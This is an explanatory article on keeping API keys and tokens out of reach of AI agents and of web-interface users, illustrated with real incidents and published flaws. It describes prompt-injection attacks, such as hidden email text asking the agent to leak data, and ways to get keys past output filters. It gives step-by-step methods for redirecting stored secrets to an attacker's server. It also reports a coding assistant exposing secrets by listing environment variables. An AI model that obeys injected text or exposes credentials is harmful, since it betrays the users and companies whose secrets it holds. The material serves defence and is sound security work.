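# Credential isolation for AI agents: storing connection secrets where neither the web interface nor the agent can read them

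## What a tool connection is and who might read its secret

Credential isolation means storing the passwords, API keys and tokens for an AI agent's connections where neither the agent nor users of its web interface can read them. The agent can still use the connections. An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output causes actions such as sending an email or changing a file. A credential is a value that proves the right to use a service, and "secret" means that value. A connection is an agent platform's stored link to one outside service, and it consists of a credential, a destination and settings.

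Web applications have long held secrets for their users, and much of credential isolation is ordinary practice in those applications. Agents add two difficulties. A model reads some text written by strangers, and it can copy anything it reads into anything it writes, so a secret it can read may turn up in a reply, a file or an email.

### One request, from the web page to the mailbox

A hypothetical company of 40 people sells booking software to dental practices. Its staff share one agent, which they reach through a web page that an outside platform runs. An administrator has connected the agent to the company's support mailbox, code repository and document store, which holds its contracts, price lists and refund policy. A support worker types "answer the newest support email" into the page.

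1. The browser sends the sentence to the platform's server, which hands it to the harness: the program that calls the model, passes its tool calls on and returns the results.
2. The harness puts together the context window, which is all the text the model can read at that step. It holds the platform's instructions, a description of each available tool and the worker's sentence.
3. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and some arguments (here, roughly, "search the mailbox, newest first, one result").
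4. The harness passes the call to the program behind the mail tool, and that program sends a request to the mail provider. The provider answers only if the request carries a valid credential.
5. The email comes back as text. The harness adds it to the context window and calls the model again. The model may ask for the refund policy from the document store, which takes a different credential, before it produces a call to send a reply.
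6. The mail program makes a second authenticated request, the provider delivers the reply, and the worker sees a closing message on the web page.

The credential is needed only when a request leaves for the outside service. The model supplies just a tool name and some arguments. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, reduces every tool to an interface that takes a name and an input and returns a string. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents, divides the work the same way. An example call published with its July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains the tool's name, "search", one argument, "otters", and some details about the calling program. The calling program attaches the credential to the request separately, in a line of metadata called a header. Isolation is possible because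 the model can do its part without the secret.

Who runs each piece varies. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI runs the harness, and the harness can call remote MCP tools directly. For "function tools", which the customer writes, the customer's own code receives each call, does the work and returns the result. The mail credential would therefore sit with OpenAI if the mail tool were a remote MCP tool, and on the customer's server if it were a function tool. The support worker would notice no difference between the two.

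An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the protocol, and the mail tool in the example may be one. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should receive only the context it needs. The full conversation stays with the host, the application that contains the agent, and one server should not be able to see into another. The mail server therefore receives the search terms but not the rest of Monday's conversation. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) forbids a server to accept or pass along tokens that were not issued for it, so a remote mail server that sits in front of a separate mail provider must hold a second credential for that provider. Servers that run on the user's own machine and talk to the agent through a local channel instead take credentials from their environment, the named values that an operating system gives a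 program when it starts.

The code repository brings in another component. To fix a bug the agent has to run commands and edit files, and the harness sends that work to a sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* defines this as an isolated environment with its own file system, command line and installed packages. Now the authenticated request may start inside the sandbox, from code that the model wrote a few seconds earlier. OpenAI, in its documentation on stored credentials, asks developers to choose a type of credential by exactly this criterion: whether OpenAI connects to an MCP server or code in the sandbox calls a service. If the platform simply puts the key in the sandbox, the model's code can read it. (A vault and a credential proxy, which store the secret elsewhere and add it to the request later, exist to avoid that.)

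### Passwords, keys and tokens

The company's document store is an old product that accepts only a user name and password, so the administrator typed both into the platform's connection form. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with giving a password to an outside application. The application has to keep the password for later use, typically in readable form. It gets far broader access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit how long that access lasts or which data it covers. The owner also cannot cut off one application without changing the password, which cuts off all of them. A break-in at any of these applications exposes the password and everything it protects.

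An engineer used an API key for the code repository. An API key is a long random string that a service generates for programs to use. She created it under her own account and pasted it into the form. Many services let the owner restrict a key to certain operations and delete it without changing the password, which addresses part of Hardt's complaint. But keys often have no expiry date, and someone has to copy the key from one web page to another, so at least one person has seen it.

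Most API keys work as bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the companion standard on bearer tokens, defines one as a token that "any party in possession of the token" can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key or anything else. The program sends the token in a header after the word "Bearer", and the service checks it. Unless the service adds a further check, a copy works as well from a thief's laptop as from the platform, so security depends heavily on who can read the token.

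The mailbox connection uses OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program use another service on a person's behalf without learning that person's password. Hardt distinguishes four roles. The resource owner is the administrator, acting for the company. The client is the agent platform. The authorization server is the mail provider's system for sign-in and consent, and the resource server is the system that holds the mail. The connection came about like this:

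1. The administrator pressed "connect mailbox", and the platform sent her browser to the authorization server with a list of the scopes it wanted. A scope is a set of operations that a service lets a token perform, such as reading mail or sending it.
2. She signed in on the mail provider's own page, read what the platform was asking for and agreed. The platform never received her password.
3. The provider sent her browser back to the platform with an authorization code, a one-time string that is no use for reading mail.
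4. The platform's server sent the code directly to the authorization server and received an access token in exchange, together with a refresh token.

Using an intermediate code keeps the access token out of the browser, where, as Hardt notes, the resource owner or other people might see it. The administrator can therefore approve the connection without seeing its secret. In Hardt's description of a web application, the tokens stay on the web server, where the person using the application cannot access them. In 2012, such connections were thus expected to keep secrets from people using the web interface, but there was no such expectation for pasted keys.

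For remote servers that support its authorization scheme, Model Context Protocol requires a form of this flow with extra checks. The client generates a random value at the start and must send it when exchanging the code for a token, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot redeem it. The client must also name the server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other.

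The platform sends the access token with every request to the mailbox. This token soon expires; it lasts 3,600 seconds in Jones and Hardt's sample response. After that, the resource server returns an error, and the platform sends the refresh token to the authorization server, which issues a new access token. The platform never sends the refresh token to the resource server. The refresh token matters more for agents than for most software because, as Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an agent may keep working long after the person who started it has left.

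A refresh token is usually more useful to a thief than an access token. In the sample case, a stolen access token stops working within the hour, while a refresh token can be used to get new access tokens for as long as the authorization server honours it. A platform that can keep a secret of its own is partly protected, because it has to authenticate itself whenever it uses a refresh token, so the thief needs that secret too. Clients without such a secret, including many programs that run on a user's own device, don't have this protection.

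### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose a stranger emails the company's support address to complain about an invoice and adds, in white text on a white background, a request to find the unpublished price list and include it in the reply. The support worker sees only the complaint, but the model also receives the hidden request and may act on it. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in OWASP's widely used list of security risks, notes that such text need not be visible to a human as long as the model processes it.

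The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the attack with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by making the database treat form entries strictly as data. A language model has no inherent line between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training and filters can make prompt injection harder, but David C concludes that it may never be completely preventable. He advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to judge the damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

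### Who might obtain the secret

Any of the 40 people at the company might read the secret. If the settings page displays the key that the engineer pasted, a colleague who opens the page can copy it. Because the key is a bearer token, the copy works until someone revokes the key, even if the colleague has left the company. Someone could also expose the key by accident while sharing their screen on a video call.

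The agent can read anything in its context window and anything its code can open in the sandbox. According to Anthropic, an early version of its service put the harness, the sandbox and the credentials in one container. A prompt injection there "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", and an attacker who obtained the tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions.

An outsider has no login, so they work through a colleague or the agent. They might trick the colleague into handing over access to the web page, or send the agent an email that manipulates it. Either way, they can read only what the colleague or the agent can read, so a secret hidden from both is safe from these attacks.

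The platform operator's systems can also recover the secret, because they have to put the real value into the request, and perhaps the staff who administer those systems can too. If another firm runs the MCP server, that firm holds whatever credential the server uses. Hiding secrets from the interface and the agent does not protect them from these parties, and it makes the company depend on these parties more, because the secrets are now stored in one place.

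Three questions apply to every connection:

- Who can read the secret?
- Who can cause it to be used?
- What does that use permit?

Someone who cannot read a secret may still be able to trigger its use. The support worker cannot read the mailbox token, but she triggers its use each time she asks for a reply, and the token permits reading the whole mailbox and sending mail in the company's name. The stranger with the white text cannot read the token either, but may also trigger its use.

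In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) scored the danger of eight threats from 1 to 25, with and without a vault made by their employer, Corvic AI. With the vault, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connection with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15, because an agent can still delete files using a hidden token that permits it. The scores are the researchers' own judgments rather than direct measurements, but a vendor has little reason to understate what its product does.

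## How secrets end up where an agent can read them

A secret often comes within an agent's reach because someone put it there to get a job done. Kenney and colleagues divide what can follow into five stages:

1. Introduction: a chat message, source file, tool definition or configuration file contains a reusable secret.
2. Propagation: the systems around the agent copy the secret into the context window, conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages.
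3. Trigger: a prompt injection, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads to the disclosure or misuse of the secret.
4. Execution: whoever now controls the token uses it to read, change, delete or publish data, or to run up costs.
5. Persistence: a long-lived token goes on working outside the agent and the session it came from.

### One pasted key and its copies

Suppose another engineer at the booking-software company wants the agent to write a script that texts reminders to patients. The agent has to test the script, so the engineer pastes the API key for the text-message service into the chat.

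The platform stores his message in the conversation history, and the harness sends that history to the model again at each step so that the model can follow the conversation. The agent then runs a test command that includes the key. The harness logs the command, and the log may go to an outside monitoring company. Some agents also keep memory files, which are notes that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. If the agent writes down how to reach the text-message service, it may include the key. When a support worker starts a new session a week later, the agent reads that note, and the key enters the session's context window without her knowing that it exists.

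The script itself may contain another copy, because models sometimes hardcode a key, or write it directly into the code. Once the agent commits the script to the code repository, every engineer with access can read the key. An error message may contain one more copy, because some services expect the key in the web address, and a failed request can produce an error that repeats the whole address. Keys sent this way routinely end up in logs, according to Okta's *Threat Research*.

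The engineer can delete his chat message, but copies of the key remain in the log, the memory file and the repository. Kenney and colleagues point out that these systems exist to retain and retrieve text, so it is hard to trace how far a key has spread. The reliable remedy is to revoke the key at the text-message service, which makes every copy useless at once.

A key can also end up where an agent can read it without passing through the chat. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes how this usually happens with services that don't support OAuth. The user writes a long-lived API key into a configuration file, and the agent application passes it to the MCP server as a command-line argument or an environment variable. Trail of Bits found this pattern in the official MCP servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the database Postgres.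 The configuration file leaves the key on the user's disk, often in readable form, and an agent that can open files on that machine may be able to read it.

Kenney and colleagues argue that a platform can be designed to remove the first two stages. If no reusable secret ever enters text the model can see or an environment its code can inspect, most places that would have held a copy never receive one. They tested a vault that works this way. The design doesn't limit what the agent can do through a connection.

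### Why an instruction to keep a secret is not an access control

It is easier to leave the key where it is and tell the model not to reveal it, but this only makes disclosure less likely. The platform's instruction, such as "never show the API key to anyone", reaches the model in the same text as the key and the stranger's email. The email may make disclosure more likely again, and nothing outside the model checks whether the next output contains the key.

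With an access control, the mail provider's program rejects any request that lacks a valid token, however the request is worded. If the only protection is an instruction to the model, an attacker can keep rewording the email until one version works. Kenney and colleagues conclude that a model "cannot be trusted as an enforcement point", and they cite a benchmark of ten defences against prompt injection in which none proved robust.

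A filter that searches the agent's replies for the key catches some leaks but not all. In the hostile email, the attacker can ask for the key backwards, in two halves, or with a space after each character. The attacker can also ask the agent to put the key in a command that contacts the attacker's website, so the key never appears in a reply.

Even a sound control has to cover every route to the secret. One version of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, runs automatically when someone posts to a project on GitHub. This version removed secrets from the environment of the commands the agent ran, but Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) reports that the agent's separate file-reading tool had no such protection. The tool could open a system file that lists the running program's environment variables, including the API key for the model. A stranger could try to trigger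 this with hostile text in a comment or bug report.

### The stolen key at METR

In March 2026 an attacker got one of METR's API keys by asking for it. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, but the server held an API key for METR's general account with a model developer. Anyone with the key could use the developer's public models at METR's expense.

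The researcher controlled the agents through a web dashboard. It was deliberately reachable from the internet, and a Google sign-in was supposed to keep strangers out. An AI model had written most of the dashboard's code, which had a flaw called "failing open", meaning that when the login check broke, the program let everyone in without any warning. The dashboard was open to the public for several days.

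METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites, such as public logs of security certificates, for names that suggested AI agents, hoping to find keys. The attacker found the dashboard, asked an agent for its API key, and got it. The attacker also added an SSH key, a credential for remote login, to the server to keep access even if the dashboard's login was fixed. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the stolen API key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model developer had given METR for free.

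METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed for so long. Its staff routinely run evaluations that use huge amounts of model output, and they were used to strange errors about usage limits, many of them spurious. Its internal usage dashboard did not show all users when the developer was rejecting requests for exceeding a limit. And because METR was not paying, no bill or budget limited the spending, and there was no way at the time to set a limit on this type of key.

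Staff eventually realised that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation and traced it to the server. They cut off all of the researcher's access, copied the server for analysis and shut it down, replaced every credential on it, and wiped the researcher's laptop. An outside security firm checked the findings. METR found no sign that the attacker had got anything beyond the one API key. It has since tightened its rules on putting METR credentials on personal machines, begun to review applications before researchers publish them, and added spending alerts to keys where it can.

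The attacker used the same page as the researcher and needed no prompt injection. A working login would have prevented the theft, as would letting the agent use the model without being able to read the key. In the second case, the attacker could still have run up costs through the open dashboard, but only until METR switched that server off, whereas a copied key works from anywhere.

### Program output that the model reads

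METR's attacker had to ask for the key, but in many agent add-ons a program prints the key into the context window without anyone asking. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in skills, which are packages of plain-language instructions and runnable scripts that teach an agent a new task. Many agent programs run these scripts directly on the user's machine, where the scripts can read any credentials the agent program can.

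The researchers took 17,022 skills at random from the 170,226 on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, as it stood on 12 February 2026. They then narrowed the sample down in three steps:

1. They searched the instructions and the code for credentials and for signs that a skill might send, print or save them. This left 3,156 skills.
2. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials, each marked so that the researchers could trace it if it turned up somewhere. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material with hostile text in it, such as a web page that told the agent to output the API key. Suspicious behaviour appeared in 1,427 skills.
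3. Three reviewers compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They cleared 907 skills that sent credentials openly and for a good reason, such as logging in to the service the skill was for.

That left 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate problems. The reviewers judged 83 of the skills malicious. The other 437 leaked secrets through carelessness. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker.

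Among the careless skills, the most common fault by far was what Chen and colleagues call information exposure, where credentials appear in console logs, debugging output or responses from a service. It affected 352 of the 437 skills (80.5%) and accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 individual problems (73.5%).

The cause is an old programming habit of printing a token to the screen to check that a login works, then forgetting to remove the line. When a developer runs the program by hand, the token appears only on the developer's own screen. When an agent runs it, the harness captures the program's output and returns it to the model as the result of the tool call, so the token enters the context window. From there it can spread to all the places that the pasted key reached. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the refresh token this way, and the researchers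 confirmed in their sandbox that a prompt injection could extract them.

The study counts a leak whenever a credential reaches a recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs, including the model. A token in the context window can therefore count as leaked even if nobody has stolen it. The abstract's claim that 89.6% of the affected skills are "immediately exploitable" also needs some care, because 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and mainly when the researchers supplied hostile text. The other 283, more than half, leaked repeatedly in ordinary use.

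The count may also be too low because the code analysis lost track of a secret once a program copied it from one variable to another, and it covered only Python and JavaScript in any depth. All the skills came from one marketplace, so the 3.1% may not hold elsewhere. But printed output reaches the context window regardless of the marketplace, because of how agent programs handle tool results.

Chen and colleagues recommend that agent programs remove recognisable credentials from printed output before the model receives it. They also found 107 skills with hardcoded credentials. Most of the developers removed them after the researchers reported the problem, but the same values remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies made by other people that the original developer does not control.

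### A disclosure with no attacker

An agent can also disclose secrets while doing the job it was given. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that NordLayer, a network security company, observed with its own monitoring tool. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The assistant needed an access token for GitLab, the service that hosted the code, and the project's written instructions pointed it to a configuration file that contained the token.

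The same file held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in each of ten sessions over three weeks. Since the model ran at an outside AI company, each reading sent all of these secrets to that company. When the assistant then came across a fresh copy of the project without the file, it listed every environment variable on the computer instead, which brought more passwords into the conversation. Its output then included a warning that it had leaked secrets and a recommendation to replace them.

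TechRadar reports no sign that anyone misused the credentials, and the AI company may never have looked at them. But the secrets had left the employer's control, and they may have remained in session records on both sides. The engineer had not asked for anything improper, and the assistant legitimately needed one token in the file. The mistake lay in the instructions and in storing that token alongside several the assistant didn't need. An instruction to ignore the other lines would have come too late, because the model receives the whole file before it can ignore any of it.

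### Secrets in public files

Some of the copies of secrets that agents and their users make end up on the open internet, where researchers can count them. Most counts come from companies that sell products for finding or managing secrets, so these companies have an interest in reporting large numbers. The counts also measure different things.

Before Claude Code runs a new command, it asks the user for permission. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command to a settings file so that it can recognise it next time, as Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains. If the command contained a password, the file now contains it too. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, an application security company, found 104,185 public copies of this file in 103,617 repositories. The files exposed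 2,539 secrets in 1,994 of those repositories (about 2%), including the owner password of a medical-records database and an administrator's cloud key that belonged to a database vendor.

Anthropic and Apiiro disagree about how the files became public. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the program tells Git, the software that tracks changes to code, to ignore the file. He concluded that developers had created these files and committed them by hand. Apiiro answers that the rule is stored in the settings of one developer's machine and is not copied with the project, so it does not protect copies on other computers. Apiiro also found that Claude was a co-author of the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets. Cybernews does not explain why this total is smaller than 1,994. Still, the finding makes it hard to attribute every case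 to developers working by hand.

Lakera, which also sells AI security products, found the same settings file in JavaScript packages that developers had published for others to install. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that of roughly 46,500 packages, 428 contained the file, and 33 of the files held live credentials. Few packages contained live credentials, but anyone who installs one of them receives the credentials too.

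Hush Security examined around 82,000 public configuration files for MCP servers. These files have a slot for each credential, which a careful user fills with a reference to a secret stored elsewhere. Hush found the credential itself in 12% of the slots, according to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*. Of these hardcoded credentials, 24% were of types that give broad access and are designed never to expire.

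Hush calls its figures a lower bound, because GitHub's search leaves out forks and limits the number of results. That is true of the number of files, but Hush did not test any of the credentials, and their owners may have revoked some of them. Of the hardcoded secrets, 55% had no format that identified the issuing company, so Hush judged them by their names, length and randomness. Such secrets are also a problem for automatic scanners and for the output filter that Chen and colleagues recommend, since both work best on recognisable patterns. Apiiro makes a similar point about passwords typed into commands, which can look like ordinary words.

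The largest count comes from GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets. It found 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. The count covers all software, and most of the secrets have no known connection with agents. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that the number of public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so the average commit was slightly less likely to contain a secret.

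GitGuardian found that commits made with the help of Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. It warns against blaming the tool alone, because developers decide what to accept and publish, and they can override warnings. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the agent from the type of project. People often use coding agents to build new projects that connect to several outside services, and those projects have more keys to leak.

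GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, were valid. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because an outsider can't test a password for a company's internal system. GitGuardian traces part of the problem to the setup guides for popular MCP servers, which often include instructions to put the key directly into the file.

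Public files are also the easiest part of the problem to measure. GitGuardian reports that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded secrets, and that around 28% of the incidents it records begin outside repositories, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira. People paste a password into a message when something has broken and a colleague needs access quickly. Companies connect their agents to these repositories and tools. At the booking-software company, an agent that searches the document store for the refund policy might also retrieve old setup notes and a database password.

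Leaked secrets tend to keep working for a long time. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Deleting a secret from a file does little to help, because Git keeps earlier versions. When Hush checked the recent history of 7,681 configurations containing credentials, it found 243 in which someone had removed a secret from the current file but left it readable in an older version.

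## Keeping a stored secret from people who use the web interface

A write-only field is one that people can set or replace through the interface but never read. Suppose the booking-software company's settings page has such a field for the code repository's key. After the engineer pastes in the key and saves it, the page shows that a key exists, but nobody at the company, including the engineer, can make the page display it. The protection covers the settings page and the API behind it, which programs use to manage connections, but not the agent. METR's attacker got a key by asking an agent for it, and a write-only field would not have prevented that.

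### Masked fields

Many settings pages mask a secret by showing a row of dots in its place, but the dots can appear whether or not the server has sent the secret to the browser. On some pages, the server sends the full value and code in the browser hides it. Anyone who can open such a page can find the secret with the browser's built-in developer tools, which show every response from the server. A write-only field prevents this because the server never sends the stored value to the browser.

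Dify, an open-source platform for building applications on language models, sent API keys to the browser in readable form until version 1.11.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-67732 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. Users without administrator rights could view the keys and reuse them, for instance to exhaust a paid quota at another company. The entry does not describe what the page displayed, but masking the keys with dots would not have protected them, because users could still read the data sent to their browsers.

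A server can also do the masking itself. Klaviyo, a marketing software company, has an API for agents' secrets that returns only the last three characters of each secret, so an administrator can tell similar keys apart. Three characters reveal almost nothing about a long random key, though they would reveal more about a short password that someone made up.

A field meant to be write-only may still expose its secrets. Apache Airflow is an open-source program that schedules data-processing jobs and stores connections to the systems they use. In version 2, people who could edit a connection could also see its secrets, as the documentation stated. Version 3 was supposed to make the secrets write-only, but according to *CVE-2025-54831* (Naik, 2025), version 3.0.3 showed them to users who had only read permission, both on the web page and through the API. The administrators' setting for hiding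 sensitive fields had no effect. Naik calls the change unintentional, doesn't explain what went wrong in the code, and advises users to upgrade to 3.0.4.

An administrator can check for both faults in a few minutes. She saves a made-up key, logs in with her least privileged account, opens the settings page with the developer tools running and searches the server's responses for it. She then requests the same connection through the API, because a page can omit a value that the API still returns.

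### From the form to the database

A pasted key passes through the engineer's browser once, on its way to the server, while OAuth tokens for the mailbox go straight to the server. The server must be able to recover both in readable form, because it has to present them to other services. It therefore can't store them as hashes, the way websites usually store their own users' passwords, since nobody can turn a hash back into the original value.

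It can encrypt the value instead. Encryption at rest means encrypting data while it sits in storage, so that a copied database or a stolen disk is unreadable without the key. That helps little if the encryption key is in the same database. A common solution is envelope encryption, which uses two keys. To save the repository key, the platform does the following:

1. The server generates a random data key and encrypts the secret with it.
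2. The server sends the data key to a separate key service, which encrypts it with a master key and sends back the result. The master key never leaves the key service.
3. The server stores the encrypted secret next to the encrypted data key and erases the readable copies of both.

The database contains only the secret encrypted with a data key, and the data key encrypted with a master key. When the agent needs the repository, the server sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks that the server has permission, decrypts the data key and returns it. The server can then decrypt the secret, add it to the outgoing request and erase the readable copies.

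The second key makes the master key easier to replace, because the platform has to re-encrypt only the short data keys and not the secrets. If every secret has its own data key, someone who obtains one data key can decrypt only one secret. The key service can also log each decryption, and an unusual burst of decryptions may be the first sign of a theft.

Envelope encryption protects against people who get the stored data without access to the key service, such as a thief with a backup, a database administrator, or an attacker who tricks the application into printing a table. It does not protect against someone who controls the running server, who could use the server's access to the key service to decrypt and steal every secret in the store. It also does not help against a flaw like Airflow's. If the server decrypts a secret and puts it in a response, the reader sees it in plain text, however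 well the database is encrypted. OpenAI's guide to vaults does not describe encryption at rest, so a customer who wants to know who controls the master key has to ask.

### Metadata, replacement and deletion

After a secret is stored, the interface can still show metadata, meaning facts about the connection other than the secret. Anthropic's developer guide, *Authenticate with vaults*, lists four write-only fields, which the API never returns: fixed tokens, access tokens, refresh tokens and the client secret with which a platform identifies itself to an OAuth provider. The API does return the type of credential, the address of the MCP server and the expiry time of an access token, according to Anthropic's technical reference, *Credentials*. An administrator can therefore see that the mailbox connection exists, which server it uses and when its token expires.

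People also need to replace a secret without reading the old one. At OpenAI, an update changes the secret but keeps the credential's ID, so nobody has to edit the settings that refer to it. Agents that are already running may not get the new secret immediately. If code in the sandbox uses the secret, OpenAI requires a new session, because the existing sandbox keeps the credential it started with. Anthropic periodically looks up credentials again during a session, so a running agent gets the replacement without a restart.

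OpenAI warns that deleting a credential from the platform does not revoke the token at the service that issued it or stop a session in progress.

### Four rights over a secret

Interfaces often put several powers behind a single "edit" button. There are four that matter here:

- Reading a secret means seeing its value.
- Replacing it means storing a new value in its place.
- Attaching it means giving an agent or an automated workflow the use of it.
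- Redirecting it means changing the destination to which the platform sends it.

The support worker needs none of these, because she only writes to an agent that already has the mailbox attached. The engineer may need to replace the repository key every few months, but she has no reason to read the old value or redirect it.

n8n is a workflow automation platform whose users build workflows out of steps called nodes, some of which run AI agents. n8n's *Share credentials securely* describes a role named "Can use". A person with this role can run and publish workflows with a colleague's credential but cannot see or edit its details. Owners and administrators of the whole installation can view and share every credential, though in team projects they can use a colleague's credential only after the colleague shares it. The description does not make clear whether "view" includes the secret's value.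 Companies on the Enterprise plan can also design their own roles. n8n's *Create custom project roles* lists separate permissions to view, edit, create, share, unshare, transfer and delete credentials, but it has no separate permission for replacing the secret or for changing its destination.

| Right | Anthropic | OpenAI | n8n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The API never returns the secret | The API never returns the secret | Hidden from people with the "Can use" role |
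| Replace | Through the API, with a key for the workspace | Through the API, with a permission to write to vaults | Part of the "edit" permission |
| Attach | Anyone with an API key for the workspace | By naming the vault when starting a session | The "Can use" role |
| Redirect | Not for MCP servers; allowed for secrets used in the sandbox | Not allowed; needs a new credential | Part of the "edit" permission |

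At Anthropic, anyone with an API key for a workspace, which is a division of a customer's account, can start a session and attach any vault in that workspace. OpenAI separates the permission to list vaults and credentials from the permission to create, update or delete them, so a company can let a monitoring program check expiry times without letting it change anything.

A flaw in n8n shows what can happen when software confuses these rights. OSV's *GHSA-6h4j-wcr9-2vg7* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, concerns the button that reconnects an OAuth account. The server checked for permission to read the credential when it should have checked for permission to update it. A colleague with read-only access could press the button, sign in to their own account and overwrite the shared token. Workflows would then run under the colleague's account without any error.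 If this happened to the token for the booking company's document store, the agent would save new contracts where the colleague could read them, even though no secret had leaked. n8n fixed the flaw in May 2026. For companies that could not upgrade immediately, the entry recommended sharing credentials only with fully trusted people and looking for tokens that had changed unexpectedly.

A second failure let people attach credentials that nobody had shared with them. One n8n node can contain a smaller workflow, stored as text in its settings. GitLab's *GHSA-cj9h-qx8g-pq2g* (2026) explains that n8n checked the credentials named by the node itself, but not those named inside the smaller workflow. Someone who could edit a shared workflow and knew the ID of a forbidden credential could add that ID to the smaller workflow, then use or extract the credential. The flaw received a severity score of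 9.9 out of 10, and n8n released fixed versions in July 2026.

### Sending a secret to the wrong server

Someone who can change where a secret is sent may not need permission to read it. Suppose the platform stores the key for the text-message service in a write-only field and the service's web address in an ordinary field beside it. A dishonest colleague with permission to edit the connection could replace the address with that of their own server, and the platform would send the key there.

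1. He changes the address to that of a server he rents.
2. He asks the agent to send a test message.
3. The platform decrypts the key, adds it to the request and sends the request to his server.
4. His server records the header that contains the key.
5. He restores the original address.

The colleague now has a bearer token that works from any computer. The field stayed write-only and the encryption worked as designed, but the platform sent the key to the address in its settings, as it does for every request.

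The obvious remedy is to restrict where a secret can be sent. This is especially important on n8n, where the general-purpose HTTP Request node sends a request to any address the workflow's author enters. n8n therefore gives many credentials a field named "Allowed HTTP Request Domains", which can permit all domains or only specific ones. GitLab's *GHSA-64xh-79j6-r5v8* (2026) describes the field's purpose as protecting shared credentials from users who, like the colleague, can use them but not view them.

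The restriction has failed repeatedly because some parts of n8n did not apply it. In the AI Agents feature, a user could point an MCP tool at any address. NVD's *CVE-2026-59207 Detail* (2026) reports that this let someone with use-only access send a shared secret to a server they controlled. The flaw affected only installations where someone had switched on the agents module and shared a domain-restricted credential with an ordinary member, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59207* (2026). n8n's own notice was dated 24 June, according to an alert from Canada's Cyber Centre (2026). Four weeks later, GitLab recorded the same fault in several nodes for AI services, where users could enter their own address for the model provider.

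Other parts of the product had the problem too. *CVE-2026-65596* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers a node for GraphQL, a language for querying web services, that ignored the list the HTTP Request node enforced. GitLab's *GHSA-3875-8gcx-7v46* (2026) describes a server function that let any logged-in user with access to a credential bypass the list. In an earlier flaw, the HTTP Request node itself checked domains incorrectly. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25631 Detail*, this affected only credentials whose lists contained wildcards, patterns such as "*.example.com" that match many addresses.

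NVD and GitLab describe possible attacks but report no actual thefts. The flaws all arose because each feature that sent requests had to check the list itself, so developers could forget the check whenever they added a feature. A platform can avoid this by sending all requests that carry secrets through one component that does the check, as host binding does at run time.

### Fixing the destination at creation

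Even if every feature obeys the list of allowed hosts, the dishonest colleague could still steal a secret by adding his own server to the list. OpenAI prevents this by not letting anyone change the list. When a developer stores a secret for use in the sandbox, she also names the hosts that may receive it. To change the hosts later, she has to create a new credential and enter the secret's value again. The colleague can create a credential that points to his own server, but he can't put the secret in it unless he already knows it, because the platform won't show him the old secret or copy it across.

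For MCP connections, OpenAI and Anthropic both lock the server's address this way. Anthropic also locks the token endpoint, where the platform sends refresh tokens. Anyone who could edit that address could wait for the access token to expire and then receive the refresh token.

The companies differ on secrets that code in the sandbox uses. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that a developer registers an API key together with the domains it can reach. But according to Anthropic's *Update Credential*, an update can replace the list of hosts without including the secret. The update can also make access "unrestricted", which leaves only the general network policy for the agent's sandbox as a limit. Someone who can update the credential and run an agent with it could therefore follow the colleague's steps if the network policy allows connections to their server. A company that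 relies on the list should let only people it would trust with the secrets update credentials.

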